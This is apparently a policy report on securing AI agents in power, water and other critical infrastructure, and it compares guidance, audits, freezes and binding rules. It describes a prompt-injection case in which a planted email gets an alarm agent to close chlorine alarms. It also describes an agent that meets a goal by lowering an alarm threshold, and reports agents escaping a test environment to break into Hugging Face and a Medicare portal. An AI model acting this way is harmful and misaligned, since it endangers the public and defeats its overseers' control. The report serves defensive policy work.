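# Policy instruments for securing AI agents in critical infrastructure

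## AI agents in critical infrastructure and the four policy instruments

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to plan steps and act through tools, accounts or other systems, rather than only answer questions. Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure would seriously harm public safety, health or the economy, such as power, water, transport, hospitals and payments. The organisations that run these systems, known as operators, have begun to give agents their own logins and tasks. Governments have four main instruments for getting operators to do this safely: voluntary guidance, mandatory audits, deployment freezes, and binding rules with penalties.

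How much harm an agent can do depends heavily on which computers it can reach. Office IT holds email, billing and customer records, and a failure there usually loses money or exposes private data. Operational technology (OT) monitors or controls physical equipment such as pumps, breakers, railway signals and chlorine dosing systems. OT equipment often stays in service for decades, and operators cannot always stop a plant to install a security patch. Many older controllers also execute any well-formed command that arrives on their network, without checking who sent it. Operators have therefore tried to keep OT separate from the office network. An agent is most useful when it can combine information from both, so installing one tends to open a path between them.

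### Advice and action

Most AI at utilities still advises people. L.E.K. Consulting's *AI Breaks Out* reports that 62% of utilities use AI to forecast energy demand and 53% use it for predictive maintenance and asset monitoring. New York's utilities use AI to predict outages and to analyse drone images of vegetation, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. In each case a person reads the output and decides what to do. A February 2026 post on the industry site Energy Central called such tools "Passive AI" and described an agent that, on detecting a faulty transformer, would also check the stock of replacements, schedule a repair crew, text the affected customers and update the compliance log.

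The same distinction between recommending and acting applies in the other sectors. A hospital tool that drafts a clinical note for a doctor to sign is an assistant, while one that books the appointment and files the request for insurance approval is an agent. A bank's software may score a payment for fraud, or it may block the payment and lock the account. Railways and airlines can use AI to predict that a part will fail, or let it order the part and take the vehicle out of service. A person has to accept a bad recommendation before it does damage, but a bad action may do damage before anyone reviews it.

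It is uncertain how many operators use AI agents, because the surveys measure different things. In a Deloitte survey reported by the trade magazine T&D World, 38% of utilities were piloting or deploying agentic AI, compared with 68% for generative AI and 100% for traditional AI. S&P Global found that 27% of energy and utility companies called agentic AI "fully integrated" across the organisation, and it expected that share to reach 38% within a year. Deloitte found at least moderate adoption among 20% of the wider group of energy, resources and industrial companies, below the average across industries. An Energy Central post described agent use at utilities as "virtually non-existent".

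These numbers are hard to reconcile, since it seems unlikely that 27% have finished integrating a technology that only 38% have tried. The 38% also includes any utility that has run a single pilot in its billing office. Perhaps a fifth to two fifths of energy companies have done something with agents. The figures do not show how many have given an agent access to physical equipment, which matters most for safety.

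Regulators lack the same information. On September 17, 2026, the New York Public Service Commission, which oversees the state's utilities, gave electric, gas and water companies 60 days to file an inventory of every use of AI in their operations, Utility Dive reported. The commission defined an AI system as one that can make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions", so the inventory must include both tools that forecast demand and agents that dispatch crews. Unless a utility lists the two kinds separately, its inventory will not show which systems can act.

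### Five ways an alarm agent can fail

In an invented but ordinary case, a water utility's control room receives hundreds of alarms a night, most of them minor, such as a sensor that has drifted or a pump that has tripped and restarted. The utility buys an agent to sort them. For each alarm, the agent reads the control system's log entry and looks up maintenance records, the weather and recent emails from contractors. It then infers a likely cause and ranks the alarm. It calls out a technician for serious alarms, and for a short list of routine faults it clears the alarm or restarts the pump itself. WWT, a technology company that sells to utilities, describes much the same sequence, ending in actions "with approvals and logging". The software would be an assistant if it only ranked alarms, but the callouts and restarts make it an agent. Its security can fail in at least five ways.

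In a prompt injection attack, an attacker plants text where an agent will read it, so that the agent follows the attacker's instructions. Suppose an attacker takes over a contractor's email account and sends a water utility a maintenance report. A line in white type states that low-chlorine alarms from one station are calibration faults to be closed until Friday. The model takes in the utility's instructions and the report as one stream of text, and no known method separates the two with complete reliability, so the agent may close the alarms. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), a public warning of December 5, covers this weakness in operators' own tools. The bureau advises designing systems that read untrusted outside information so that they cannot initiate payments, modify records or change settings until a person has validated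 the step.

Giving an agent excess privilege may cause no immediate problem. An installer who is short of time might give an agent that only needs to read alarms and restart a few pumps an engineer's existing account, which can also open valves and change chemical dosing at every site. An injected instruction, a mistake or a stolen password could then affect everything the account can access. The remedy is least privilege, which means giving an account only the access its task needs. The FBI says that attackers are already hijacking service accounts and the tokens that programs use to log in to one another, because activity from them blends into normal business. It recommends replacing permanent machine credentials with short-lived ones restricted to a specific task.

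An agent can take unintended actions even when no one is attacking it. For example, if a manager tells an agent to halve the number of open alarms, the agent might lower the pressure at which the low-pressure alarm sounds. There would be fewer open alarms, but the control room would no longer be warned of some pressure drops that would previously have triggered the alarm.

In a vendor compromise, an intruder who breaks into the company that supplies a utility's agent may get the credentials, or the update channel, for all of that company's customers at once. An FBI alert from November, reprinted in Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026), reports that a compromise affecting customers of ConnectWise Cloud Backup led to attempted sign-ins at more than 2,250 downstream customer accounts. That was a backup service, and an attempted sign-in is not a break-in, but a vendor whose product restarts pumps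 holds access that is at least as attractive to intruders.

The last failure, an unannounced model change, can happen even when everyone acts in good faith. A vendor might replace the agent's underlying model with a newer one over a weekend. The login, screens and software version stay the same, but the new model ranks chlorine alarms below pump faults. Utilities guard against such surprises with change control, in which an operator reviews and records a change before it takes effect, but this works only for changes the operator knows about. *AI Change Management for Utilities*, by the power-industry consultancy Ampyx Cyber, points out that a vendor's update can alter an AI tool's behaviour without changing the configuration baseline that grid standards require utilities to maintain.

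The operator can fix some of these faults alone, because it decides what the agent may read, which account it uses and which actions need a person's approval. It has much less control over a breach at the vendor or a change of model, and may not learn of either until afterwards. A rule that binds the operator can therefore address those two problems only through its contract with the vendor or through limits the operator has already placed on the agent.

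### The incidents that moved policy in 2026

Policy on operators concerns agents that operators choose to run, such as the alarm agent. Attackers also run agents, as do AI developers during tests. Those agents can attack an operator that has never bought one, and they drew most of the political attention in 2026.

In July OpenAI disclosed that an agent running on its models had broken into Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models and datasets. According to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI was measuring how well two models could exploit known software flaws and had loosened their usual safeguards to see their full ability. The agent escaped a test environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate, reached the internet and entered Hugging Face's systems to get the hidden answers to the test. Hugging Face reported that the intruder had accessed several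 credentials and a limited set of internal datasets.

The experts Stokel-Walker interviewed disagreed about whether "rogue" was the right word. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, said that the agent had done what it was asked and cheated along the way. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the safety organisation Apollo Research, accepted the word because the behaviour was so far from what OpenAI intended, but not as a claim that the agent had malicious goals. The dispute matters little to an operator, because either way the action was unintended, the same fault as the alarm agent's raised threshold but on a far larger scale.

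The second case involved Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Early on June 19, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from one government institute, then hacked into a Medicare statistics portal. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by August 12, after a retrospective review of billions of test and training runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible, on September 10, 83 days after the breach, and the agency's staff noticed the email the next afternoon. The Prime Minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reported, when the government made the matter public, that the agent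 had retrieved both public and non-public files. OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence of access to patient-level records.

Both incidents occurred during a developer's own work. Stokel-Walker reports that the Hugging Face break-in happened during a capability test, and OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) states that the Australian access happened "during internal training and evaluation". Services Australia, the victim, had not deployed the agent. The two cases are strong evidence of what a capable agent may do with a loosely worded goal. They provide little evidence of how often operators' own agents fail, because those agents usually run with safeguards that OpenAI had removed or reduced.

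Governments still responded, and some of their responses would bind or guide operators. Australia set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and the episode strengthened its government's case for an AI safety law in 2027. In the United States, *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) described three bills. The Stop Rogue AI Act would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, write security standards for organisations that deploy agents, including tamper-proof logs and a running inventory of agents. Senator Mark Warner's bill would create independent bodies to vet agent vendors. A third would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading AI firms to shut down or slow models it considers too dangerous. Sabin noted that AI bills had made little progress in that Congress. *UK Government Announces Sweeping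 New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) described British plans that include amending the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill so that serious AI incidents and near misses are identified and reported. Muncaster quotes an industry representative, Carla Baker of Palo Alto Networks, who objected that reporting achieves little unless someone is watching what agents do as they run. The Medicare dates support her objection, since OpenAI had not yet noticed the incident in June and so could not have reported it then.

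The FBI's December warning is mostly about attackers' use of AI agents. Since at least October, the bureau said, hackers have used them against organisations in several critical infrastructure sectors worldwide, automating the work from first scan to data theft. (The notice calls AI "super intelligence" because of an executive order, as Skinner (2026) explains in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*.) One tool, ARTEX, has let some intruders go from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours, according to the November alert. The damage to infrastructure is harder to judge. The December notice names no victims, as Constantin (2026) observed in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*, but Skinner reports that the federal cybersecurity agency CISA has responded to "numerous" attacks that used automated AI tools.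 These attacks also matter for how operators secure their own agents, because fast automated intruders look for accounts with excessive privileges.

### The four instruments

Voluntary guidance is official advice or a standard that organizations can ignore without penalty. The joint guidance on agents from the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) is an example. The water utility could learn from it that its agent should not be using an engineer's account and still let the agent use that account.

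A mandatory audit is a legally required examination of the operator's security by a regulator or an approved third party. An auditor would ask the utility for its list of accounts and find that a machine was using the engineer's login. Auditors of the North American power grid have begun to look at this. In 2026, federal staff flagged AI tools' access, according to Ampyx Cyber's *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings*.

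A deployment freeze is an order or decision that stops the utility from installing, expanding or running such agents until a condition is met, for instance that the vendor can prove which model is in use. In the meantime, the utility goes back to sorting alarms by hand, which has its own risks.

Enforced regulation imposes binding security duties, backed by inspection and penalties. A regulator might prohibit the utility from letting any agent change chemical dosing without a person's approval, and fine it for a breach.

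In practice the instruments overlap. The standards in the Stop Rogue AI Act would be voluntary for most organisations, but the bill would push federal contractors bidding for new work to meet them. New York's commission began with an inventory and said it would judge utilities' procedures against "commonly accepted AI Governance frameworks", which makes voluntary documents part of a regulator's assessment.

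### Who holds authority over operators

No single body in the United States, the European Union or Britain supervises agents across all infrastructure. Authority is divided by sector, and the bodies below mostly acquired theirs for reasons unrelated to AI.

| Sector | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) and the grid reliability body NERC for the bulk grid; state commissions for local networks | National authorities under NIS2; national energy regulators | Ofgem, with the government's energy department |
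| Water | Environmental Protection Agency; state agencies | National authorities under NIS2 | Drinking Water Inspectorate, for the environment department (England) |
| Transport | Transportation Security Administration; Coast Guard for ports | National authorities under NIS2; aviation safety authorities | Department for Transport; Civil Aviation Authority |
| Hospitals | Department of Health and Human Services, chiefly for patient data | National authorities under NIS2 | Department of Health and Social Care (England) |
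| Banks | Federal Reserve and other federal and state bank supervisors | National supervisors, and the European Central Bank for the largest euro-area banks, under DORA | Prudential Regulation Authority; Financial Conduct Authority |

NIS2 is the EU's general cybersecurity directive for essential services, which each member state writes into its own law. DORA, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, is a finance regulation that applies directly. Britain similarly covers the first four sectors with its Network and Information Systems Regulations and banks with the financial regulators' own rules.

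The American arrangement is the most uneven. A large power company must meet detailed cybersecurity standards overseen by FERC and NERC. The water utility in the example has far lighter federal duties. Under a 2018 law, water systems serving more than 3,300 people must assess their risks and certify to the Environmental Protection Agency that they have done so. Agencies' authority can also overlap. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* describes how one cyber incident at a utility can require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition of an incident.

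Nearly all of this authority applies to the operator. A water regulator that found a dangerous change of model in an alarm agent would normally have to raise it with the utility, which did not make the change and may have no contractual right to reverse it. Finance is the main exception, because bank supervisors in all three jurisdictions have some power to examine or oversee important technology suppliers.

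## How a policy instrument changes an operator's decision

An operator that runs an AI agent decides whether each security control is worth its cost. Policy works by changing that decision. The usual analysis comes from the economics of crime. In *Crime and Punishment*, Becker (1968) assumed that people break a rule when they expect to gain more from doing so than from using their time and resources another way. He wrote the expected utility of an offence as p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y), where Y is the income from the offence, p the chance of conviction, f the punishment and U the value a person puts on money. A higher p or f makes the offence less attractive. Becker meant the model to cover every kind of violation, including tax evasion and traffic offences, so it also fits an operator that skips a required security measure.

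An operator has a second reason to act, because it loses money when its own systems fail. It will therefore buy some protection without any law, but usually too little. In *The Economics of Cybersecurity*, Moore (2010) traced many security failures to organisations that defend a system without bearing the full cost when it fails. Electricity companies, for example, saved money by moving their control systems onto ordinary internet technology, but society would bear most of the cost of a long outage.

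### The decision in numbers

Together, these two ideas give a rule for an operator that cares only about money. It adopts a control when

C < Δp × L + d × F

Here C is the control's yearly cost, Δp is how much the control lowers the yearly probability of an incident, and L is the operator's own loss if one happens. d is the yearly chance that a regulator detects that the control is missing, and F is the penalty.

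Suppose the water utility with the alarm agent could give the agent its own restricted account and keep an engineer on call day and night to approve its pump restarts. In this illustration, these controls would cost $400,000 a year, mostly in wages, and cut the yearly chance of a serious incident from 5% to 2%. An incident would cost the utility $5 million in repairs and claims, and society $40 million in all, including illness and closed businesses. The utility's expected gain from the controls is 3% of $5 million, or $150,000 a year, and society's is 3% of $40 million, or $1.2 million. Society's expected gain is three times what the controls cost, but the utility saves money by going without them.

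Suppose the utility also faces a $1.2 million penalty for not having the control. If the regulator detects 5% of violations each year, the expected penalty is $60,000 and the utility's total gain from complying is $210,000, still well short of the cost. At 25% detection, the expected penalty is $300,000 and the total gain is $450,000, so the utility complies. Complying becomes worthwhile at a detection rate of about 21%.

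British figures suggest how far the social losses from a cyberattack can exceed the private ones. *Cyber Security and Resilience Bill introduced to parliament* (2025), from the technology law society SCL, puts the average cost of a significant cyberattack in the UK at over £190,000 and cites an official estimate that an attack on critical infrastructure could temporarily raise government borrowing by more than £30 billion. The comparison is loose because the first figure is an average across the economy and the second describes a severe case. The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) concluded, as Moore did, that such spillovers can make it rational for a private firm to underinvest in security.

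### Raising the chance of detection or the size of the fine

The regulator in the example could instead leave detection at 5% and raise the fine above $5 million. An operator that weighs only averages would treat the two policies as equivalent. Becker reported that people with judicial experience commonly believed the probability of punishment matters more than its size, but added that none of the prominent theories explained why. *Environmental Management Responses to Punishment* presented hypothetical choices to environmental managers at American businesses and found that the managers were equally sensitive to probability and size. But a small utility may be unable to pay a very large fine, and a regulator that knows this may never impose it.

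Detection depends on how often inspectors visit and how likely they are to spot the fault. If inspectors visit every five years and notice an over-privileged agent account on one visit in four, d is 5%. If they visit every two years and notice it half the time, d is 25%. Training inspectors to look for machine accounts can therefore raise d as much as hiring more inspectors.

Operators respond to how likely they think detection is, which may be far from the true likelihood. According to the EPA's summary of a survey of 233 American firms, the firms had heard of far fewer environmental fines than regulators imposed, and tended to remember only the largest fines and the cases that ended in jail. Long gaps between audits may weaken deterrence further. In the model from *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (2025), each period without an audit makes it seem more likely that the regulator lacks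 the capacity to inspect. If calculating firms are already violating the rules, this lowers expected detection and makes undetected violations more likely.

### Which terms each instrument changes

Guidance can lower C, because a utility that receives a tested design for a restricted account doesn't have to pay a consultant to create one. It can also correct a manager's estimate of Δp or L. An audit raises d and may reveal faults that managers would have fixed had they known about them. A binding rule adds F. Policies outside the four instruments can change the same terms. For example, a subsidy lowers C, and a law that lets victims sue raises L.

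Under a freeze, the utility can no longer run the agent without the control, so it chooses between running the agent with the control and having no agent. Suppose the agent saves $600,000 a year in labour and causes all the incident risk in the example. With the control in place, the utility spends $400,000 a year on it and expects to lose $100,000 a year to the remaining 2% risk, so it is $100,000 a year better off complying than giving up the agent. If the agent saved only $450,000 a year, the utility would give it up.

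Some operators will cut back on agents without being ordered to. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) models a firm that simultaneously decides how widely to deploy AI and how much to spend on defence. In the model, more capable systems have wider access, so a breach does more damage. If θ is capability and λ is the severity of a breach, both on the model's own scale, the firm deploys less AI as θ rises whenever λ is above 1 and θ is still below λ. Once θ passes λ, the productivity gains outweigh the added risk and deployment grows again. Better containment, such as least privilege and separated networks, lowers λ and makes wider deployment worthwhile, so a security rule could increase the use of agents. These results depend on access growing with capability, which Choi presents as a condition found in some organisations. Where a firm can deploy a better model without giving it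 more access, greater capability no longer reduces deployment.

### How strict a rule should be

Several models conclude that a legal minimum for security spending can correct for the gap between private and social gain. In *Cyber Risk and Security Investment*, published by the Bank of Canada, firms spend too little on security because clients cannot observe how much they spend. Either a required minimum or a law that shifts losses from clients to firms corrects this. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) considers institutions that can infect one another. Each institution's spending shortfall depends on how many others a compromise could spread to, directly or indirectly. A required minimum restores the social optimum, but the right minimum differs between institutions, so a single standard for a whole sector would miss it.

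These results assume that the regulator knows the right level of security. Moore cited legal research showing that rules set in advance work badly when the regulator lacks information about the possible harm or is unsure what the minimum standard should be. He argued that cybersecurity has both problems. They are probably worse for AI agents, because there is little incident history from which to estimate Δp.

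A rule on operators may also change what vendors do. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a market in which a provider supplies an AI system that other firms build on. In this market, a safety requirement on those firms can raise the provider's investment in safety as well as their own, but an overly strict requirement may drive the provider out. The water utility could then lose the vendor that maintains its agent.

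### What the formula leaves out

The formula describes an operator that knows its risks, can afford the remedy and cares only about money. When one of these assumptions is false, a larger fine may have little effect on the operator's decision.

A manager who has never heard of prompt injection sees no value in a defence against it. Winter and May (2001), in *Motivation for Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, found that awareness of the rules played a critical role in whether Danish farmers complied. Operators also learn little from one another's failures. As Moore noted, when a utility keeps quiet about a compromised remote login at a power station, other power companies underestimate the chance of the same attack. Guidance and compulsory incident reporting both address ignorance, as does an audit, though only for the operator audited. Reporting could also help buyers tell secure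 agents from insecure ones. A utility that cannot tell them apart will not pay extra for security, so vendors have little reason to provide it.

Operators that lack money or staff need a different remedy. A town water system with one IT employee cannot staff overnight approvals however large the fine, and paying a fine would leave it less to spend on security. Fixler (2024), of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, made a similar point about small freight railways facing new federal cybersecurity requirements and urged Congress to give them grants for equipment and staff. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) recommends subsidised security services for organisations without the funds or expertise. It also proposes letting people sue a company that lost their data after failing to take reasonable precautions. That measure is better suited to organisations that can pay for security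 but choose not to.

Utilities often recover their costs from customers, which changes who pays for the control and the penalty. In much of the United States, a state commission sets a private utility's prices to cover the costs it approves. If the commission approves the $400,000, customers pay it and the control costs shareholders almost nothing. If the commission refuses, or takes years to decide, shareholders bear the cost. The commission may therefore influence security more than the agency that inspects the utility. A publicly owned utility has no shareholders, so the people the rule protects pay its fines through their bills or taxes. For such a utility, an order to fix the fault by a set date, with a named manager responsible, is likely to work better than a fine.

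An incident or a penalty can also damage an operator's reputation once the public hears of it. Moore cited research that found that companies' share prices fell after they reported data breaches. A monopoly water supplier can't lose customers to a rival and may have no share price, but it still faces scrutiny from journalists and local politicians. Regulators can use this pressure by publishing penalties and audit results, if they leave out details an attacker could exploit.

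Many managers also comply because they think a rule is legitimate or feel obliged to obey the law. Winter and May found that normative and social motives influenced farmers as much as calculation did, and that coercion by inspectors could backfire. Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan (2005), in *General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior*, concluded from the 233-firm survey that most firms were already complying for other reasons. News of a penalty against another firm mainly reminded them to check their routines and reassured them that compliance was not foolish. Rorie, Simpson and colleagues (2018), in *Examining Procedural Justice and Legitimacy in Corporate Offending and Beyond-Compliance Behavior*, found that fairness and legitimacy mattered only to those managers who dealt directly with regulators. Inspections are therefore the instrument best suited to strengthening this motive,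 if inspectors listen to the operator and let it contest their findings.

Because operators fail to comply for different reasons, a single measure may work on some and not others. Consistent with this, a literature review published by the EPA found that environmental monitoring and enforcement deter both inspected firms and others, though responses vary. In *What Works?*, Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues (2016) pooled 58 studies of corporate crime and found a consistent deterrent effect only where authorities combined several measures.

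### How to judge the evidence

A study of any instrument may measure paperwork, controls or incidents. For the alarm agent, the paperwork is a written policy on machine accounts, the control is an account that cannot change chemical dosing, and the incident is a wrong dose reaching customers. A utility can easily have the policy without restricting the account. Moore called compliance-driven security "at best a qualified failure" and, as an example of weak certification, cited card-payment keypads that people had defeated with paper clips even though they were certified as tamper-proof.

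Incidents are the most important outcome to measure, but serious ones are rare, which makes them hard to study. To reliably detect a fall from 5% to 2% in the share of utilities that have a serious incident each year, a researcher would need to follow roughly 600 utilities with the control and 600 without it for a year. Recorded incidents may also rise as security improves, because better monitoring and reporting duties reveal break-ins that operators would have missed or hidden. Studies that measure controls instead of incidents are often the best available compromise, as long as someone has tested the controls and not just asked operators about them.

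In a randomised trial, a regulator might randomly choose 200 of 400 utilities to audit this year. The two groups should be alike apart from the audit, so the audit probably caused any large difference between them later. Regulators can randomise audits or warning letters fairly easily, but they can rarely impose fines or bans at random.

A before-and-after comparison is weaker, because other things change at the same time. An audit programme that began in September 2026 would have coincided with the wave of automated attacks that the FBI described, so incidents could have risen even if the audits worked. A comparison group helps account for such changes. If incidents rose from 10 to 12 per 100 audited utilities and from 10 to 16 per 100 similar utilities without audits, the audits may have prevented about four incidents per 100 utilities. This estimate is reliable only if incidents would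 have risen by the same amount in both groups without the audits. Moore described a study of this type that used the different dates on which American states adopted breach-notification laws. The study found a small fall in identity fraud after adoption.

Surveys show what managers know and believe, but they are poor evidence of cause. In a survey published by Oregon DEQ, the state's environmental regulator, 38% of companies had made changes after hearing about inspections and 14% after hearing about penalties against other firms. Companies may simply hear about inspections more often, so the gap does not prove that inspections deter more than penalties. Some companies would also have made the changes anyway. Surveys built on invented scenarios, like the one Rorie and colleagues used, can vary the circumstances at random to isolate what changes managers' answers, but managers may act differently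 when the control costs real money.

The most common problem is selection effects, which arise when the operators that adopt a measure already differ from those that do not. Suppose 2% of utilities that follow official guidance have an incident in a year, compared with 5% of the rest. The guidance may have helped, or the utilities that followed it may be large ones that already had good security teams. Selection can also make a measure look less effective than it is, because large operators attract more attackers and inspectors tend to visit sites they already suspect.

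Choi also quotes an IBM statistic that 97% of organisations that reported AI-related security incidents lacked proper AI access controls. This doesn't show how much the controls help, because there is no matching figure for organisations that had no incident. That figure might be high too, since only 22% of organisations in a Cloud Security Alliance survey that Choi cites applied access-control frameworks consistently.

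Even a sound study of conventional security may not apply to agents. Findings about how managers respond to inspectors and fines probably do, since the same managers will decide what an agent may do. Evidence on preventing incidents applies better to some controls than to others. A restricted account limits an agent much as it limits an employee, but change control is less dependable because it can miss a model change that the vendor doesn't announce.

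## What voluntary guidance asks of operators

The main official advice for organisations that run agents is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), from ASD's ACSC, the Australian government's cyber security centre. Five other agencies from the Five Eyes countries co-wrote it, including CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) in the United States. They published it on May 1, about two months before the Hugging Face break-in became public.

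The agencies give their strictest advice in the introduction, telling organisations to "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". They add that no agent should have broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. They also advise organisations to consider simplifying or dropping a repetitive task before giving it to an agent.

Read literally, the advice to keep agents to low-risk tasks would rule out some of what the water utility bought its alarm agent to do. Ranking alarms may be low-risk, but restarting a pump that tripped because of a burst main could flood a street. The agencies don't define "low-risk" but ask operators to classify each action by its potential impact, its likelihood and how easily someone could reverse it, so the utility that wants to use the agent also decides whether that use is acceptable. They also recommend controls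 for high-stakes actions, which operators wouldn't need if they kept to low-risk tasks. They probably expect many operators to go further than the introduction advises, since they note that agents already support "mission-critical capabilities".

### Risks, controls and pace

The agencies sort the risks into five categories and illustrate each with an invented case.

| Risk | The agencies' example | A control they recommend |
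|---|---|---|
| Privilege | A purchasing agent has wide access to finance, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool it uses, then alters contracts and approves payments. | Give each agent the minimum access for its task |
| Design and configuration | A customer-support agent relies on permissions it obtained at start-up, so an intruder in a third-party component can keep using them. | Check permission at every request |
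| Behaviour | An insider asks a software-update agent to "clean up the firewall logs" as well, and it deletes them. | Hold any request to delete logs until a person approves it |
| Structural | Several linked agents accept one another's errors, and one selects a malicious tool that compromises another. | Restrict agents to an approved list of tools |
| Accountability | A group of agents makes a wrong payment, and scattered logs do not show which one caused it. | Keep a single log of exchanges between agents |

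A utility with one alarm agent would worry most about privilege and behaviour risks. Structural and accountability risks would grow if it later bought a second agent to schedule repairs and let the two exchange instructions.

The agencies list more than 100 recommended practices for the design, development, deployment and operation of agents. They address the first two stages mainly to the companies that build and sell agents, and the other two to vendors and operators. Operators can still use the design and development lists to question vendors. For example, the agencies recommend that developers include a way to restore an earlier version of an agent that behaved well. This would help a utility if its agent misbehaved after the vendor replaced the model, but the utility could not build it alone. Because the agencies do not rank the practices, a town water system with one IT employee has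 to guess which few matter most, while a national grid company can assign a team to work through them.

The agencies recommend adding access and autonomy in steps. A utility's alarm agent, for example, might spend three months only ranking alarms while engineers compare its rankings with their own. It could then start clearing alarms from drifting sensors, and much later restart pumps at one station. The utility would keep testing the agent and take autonomy away after failures. When uncertain, the agent should stop and refer the decision to a person.

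This advice is sensible, but it gives the utility no clear test for when an agent is ready for the next step. The agencies concede that existing evaluation methods can miss critical problems, making reliable validation of an agent's security "nearly impossible". Until methods improve, they want operators to prioritize resilience, reversibility and containment over efficiency.

### The operational technology principles and NIST's work

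Because pump controllers are operational technology, the utility would also need an earlier document, CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). Nine agencies from the Five Eyes countries, Germany and the Netherlands published it on December 3. As examples of the risks in physical plant, CISA cites process models that drift over time and AI that bypasses a safety process. Drift can occur without an attack or a software update. As pumps wear and demand changes, a model that was accurate when the utility installed it may start to classify a dangerous pressure as normal.

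CDO Magazine's *CISA Unveils 4 Principles for the Secure Integration of AI* (2025) lists the document's four principles. The first is to understand the particular risks of AI in OT. The others cover whether AI is justified for the task, how the operator governs and tests it, and how people oversee it once it is running.

NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), which began in February, is meant to produce "voluntary guidelines" and support industry-led technical standards for agents. One of its goals is for agents to be "widely adopted with confidence", a different emphasis from the Five Eyes advice to keep them to low-risk tasks. The law firm Pillsbury reported that NIST planned listening sessions for finance, health care and education, a list that omits power, water and transport.

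NIST's work on identity matters most for the alarm agent. In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (NCCoE, 2026), a concept paper from NIST's cybersecurity centre, still treated how an organisation might identify an agent as an open question. By August, NIST was telling organisations they could already use tightly scoped credentials, although the underlying standards would need to evolve. On September 15, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens. Booth's post *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) followed on October 27.

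In October NIST, CISA and the NSA also released ten voluntary practices for handling incidents, which *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (gHale, 2026) summarises for an industrial security site. ("SI" stands for super intelligence.) The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but may also apply to those that deploy them. They define a control incident as a significant action that breaks the operator's limits and that neither the operator nor an attacker instructed. The alarm agent lowering an alarm threshold would probably qualify, but closing chlorine alarms because of a planted email would not, since an attacker gave the instruction. A utility that recorded only control incidents would therefore miss prompt injection.

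### Least privilege at the water utility

ASD's ACSC and its partners call strict adherence to least privilege "critical". At the water utility, an installer has given the alarm agent an engineer's account. To follow the guidance, the utility would first create a separate identity for the agent, with its own cryptographic key, and enter it in a register of approved agents. Its systems would refuse any agent or key not on the register.

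The utility would then list the agent's tasks and permit only those: reading alarms and maintenance records, clearing named types of alarm, and restarting named pumps. The agent should not be able to change chemical dosing, alarm thresholds, its own permissions or its own activity logs.

The agencies also recommend replacing the agent's permanent password with credentials that expire when a job is complete. To restart a pump, the agent might request a credential that works on that pump for two minutes. The system would check the agent's permission each time, so if an engineer withdrew it at 2 a.m., a restart at 2:01 would fail.

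Modern office software can often enforce such limits, but many older pump controllers cannot. For those, the utility would have to install a gateway, a simple program that forwards restart commands for the listed pumps and rejects everything else, and block every other network route from the agent to the controllers. Control-room software may also offer only broad roles such as "operator" and "engineer", neither of which matches the agent's tasks. NIST warned that moving to a modern authorisation system does not automatically fix overly broad access.

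A written policy would not show whether the utility had done any of this. Comparing an export of the account's actual permissions with the list of tasks would give better evidence. Better still, an engineer could use the agent's credentials to try to change a chlorine dose on a copy of the control system. The attempt should fail, and the log should record it. The utility would need to repeat the test, because staff tend to add permissions when a new task is urgent and forget to remove them. Reading old logs is a poor substitute for testing because, as the agencies point out, an attacker who acts through a trusted agent leaves entries that look legitimate.

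An agent can pass this test and still do harm with the access it has. In the planted-email attack, the agent closed low-chlorine alarms, which it may have been allowed to do. To prevent that, someone has to consider how an attacker could misuse each permitted action, then remove chlorine alarms from the list of those the agent can close.

All this evidence stays inside the utility unless the utility chooses to share it. The guidance includes no certificate, reporting duty or public list of the organisations that follow it.

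### How guidance acquires force

An operator can make a recommendation binding on its vendor by writing it into a contract. The water utility could require 30 days' notice of any model change and the right to keep the old version in the meantime. A large utility may get such terms, while a small one usually has to accept the vendor's standard contract. Governments are larger buyers than any utility, and the Stop Rogue AI Act would use their purchasing power.

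Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the bill in September 2026. According to *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), from Gottheimer's office, NIST would write standards for finding every agent on a network, verifying who built and operates it, monitoring it in real time and revoking its access. Verification could not rely on the vendor's word alone. Federal agencies and contractors would have to apply these safeguards when they buy and deploy agents. NIST would have a year from enactment to produce the standards, Sabin reported.

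A water utility without federal contracts could ignore the standards. It might still benefit if its vendor also sold to federal agencies and found it cheaper to build one compliant product for all its customers.

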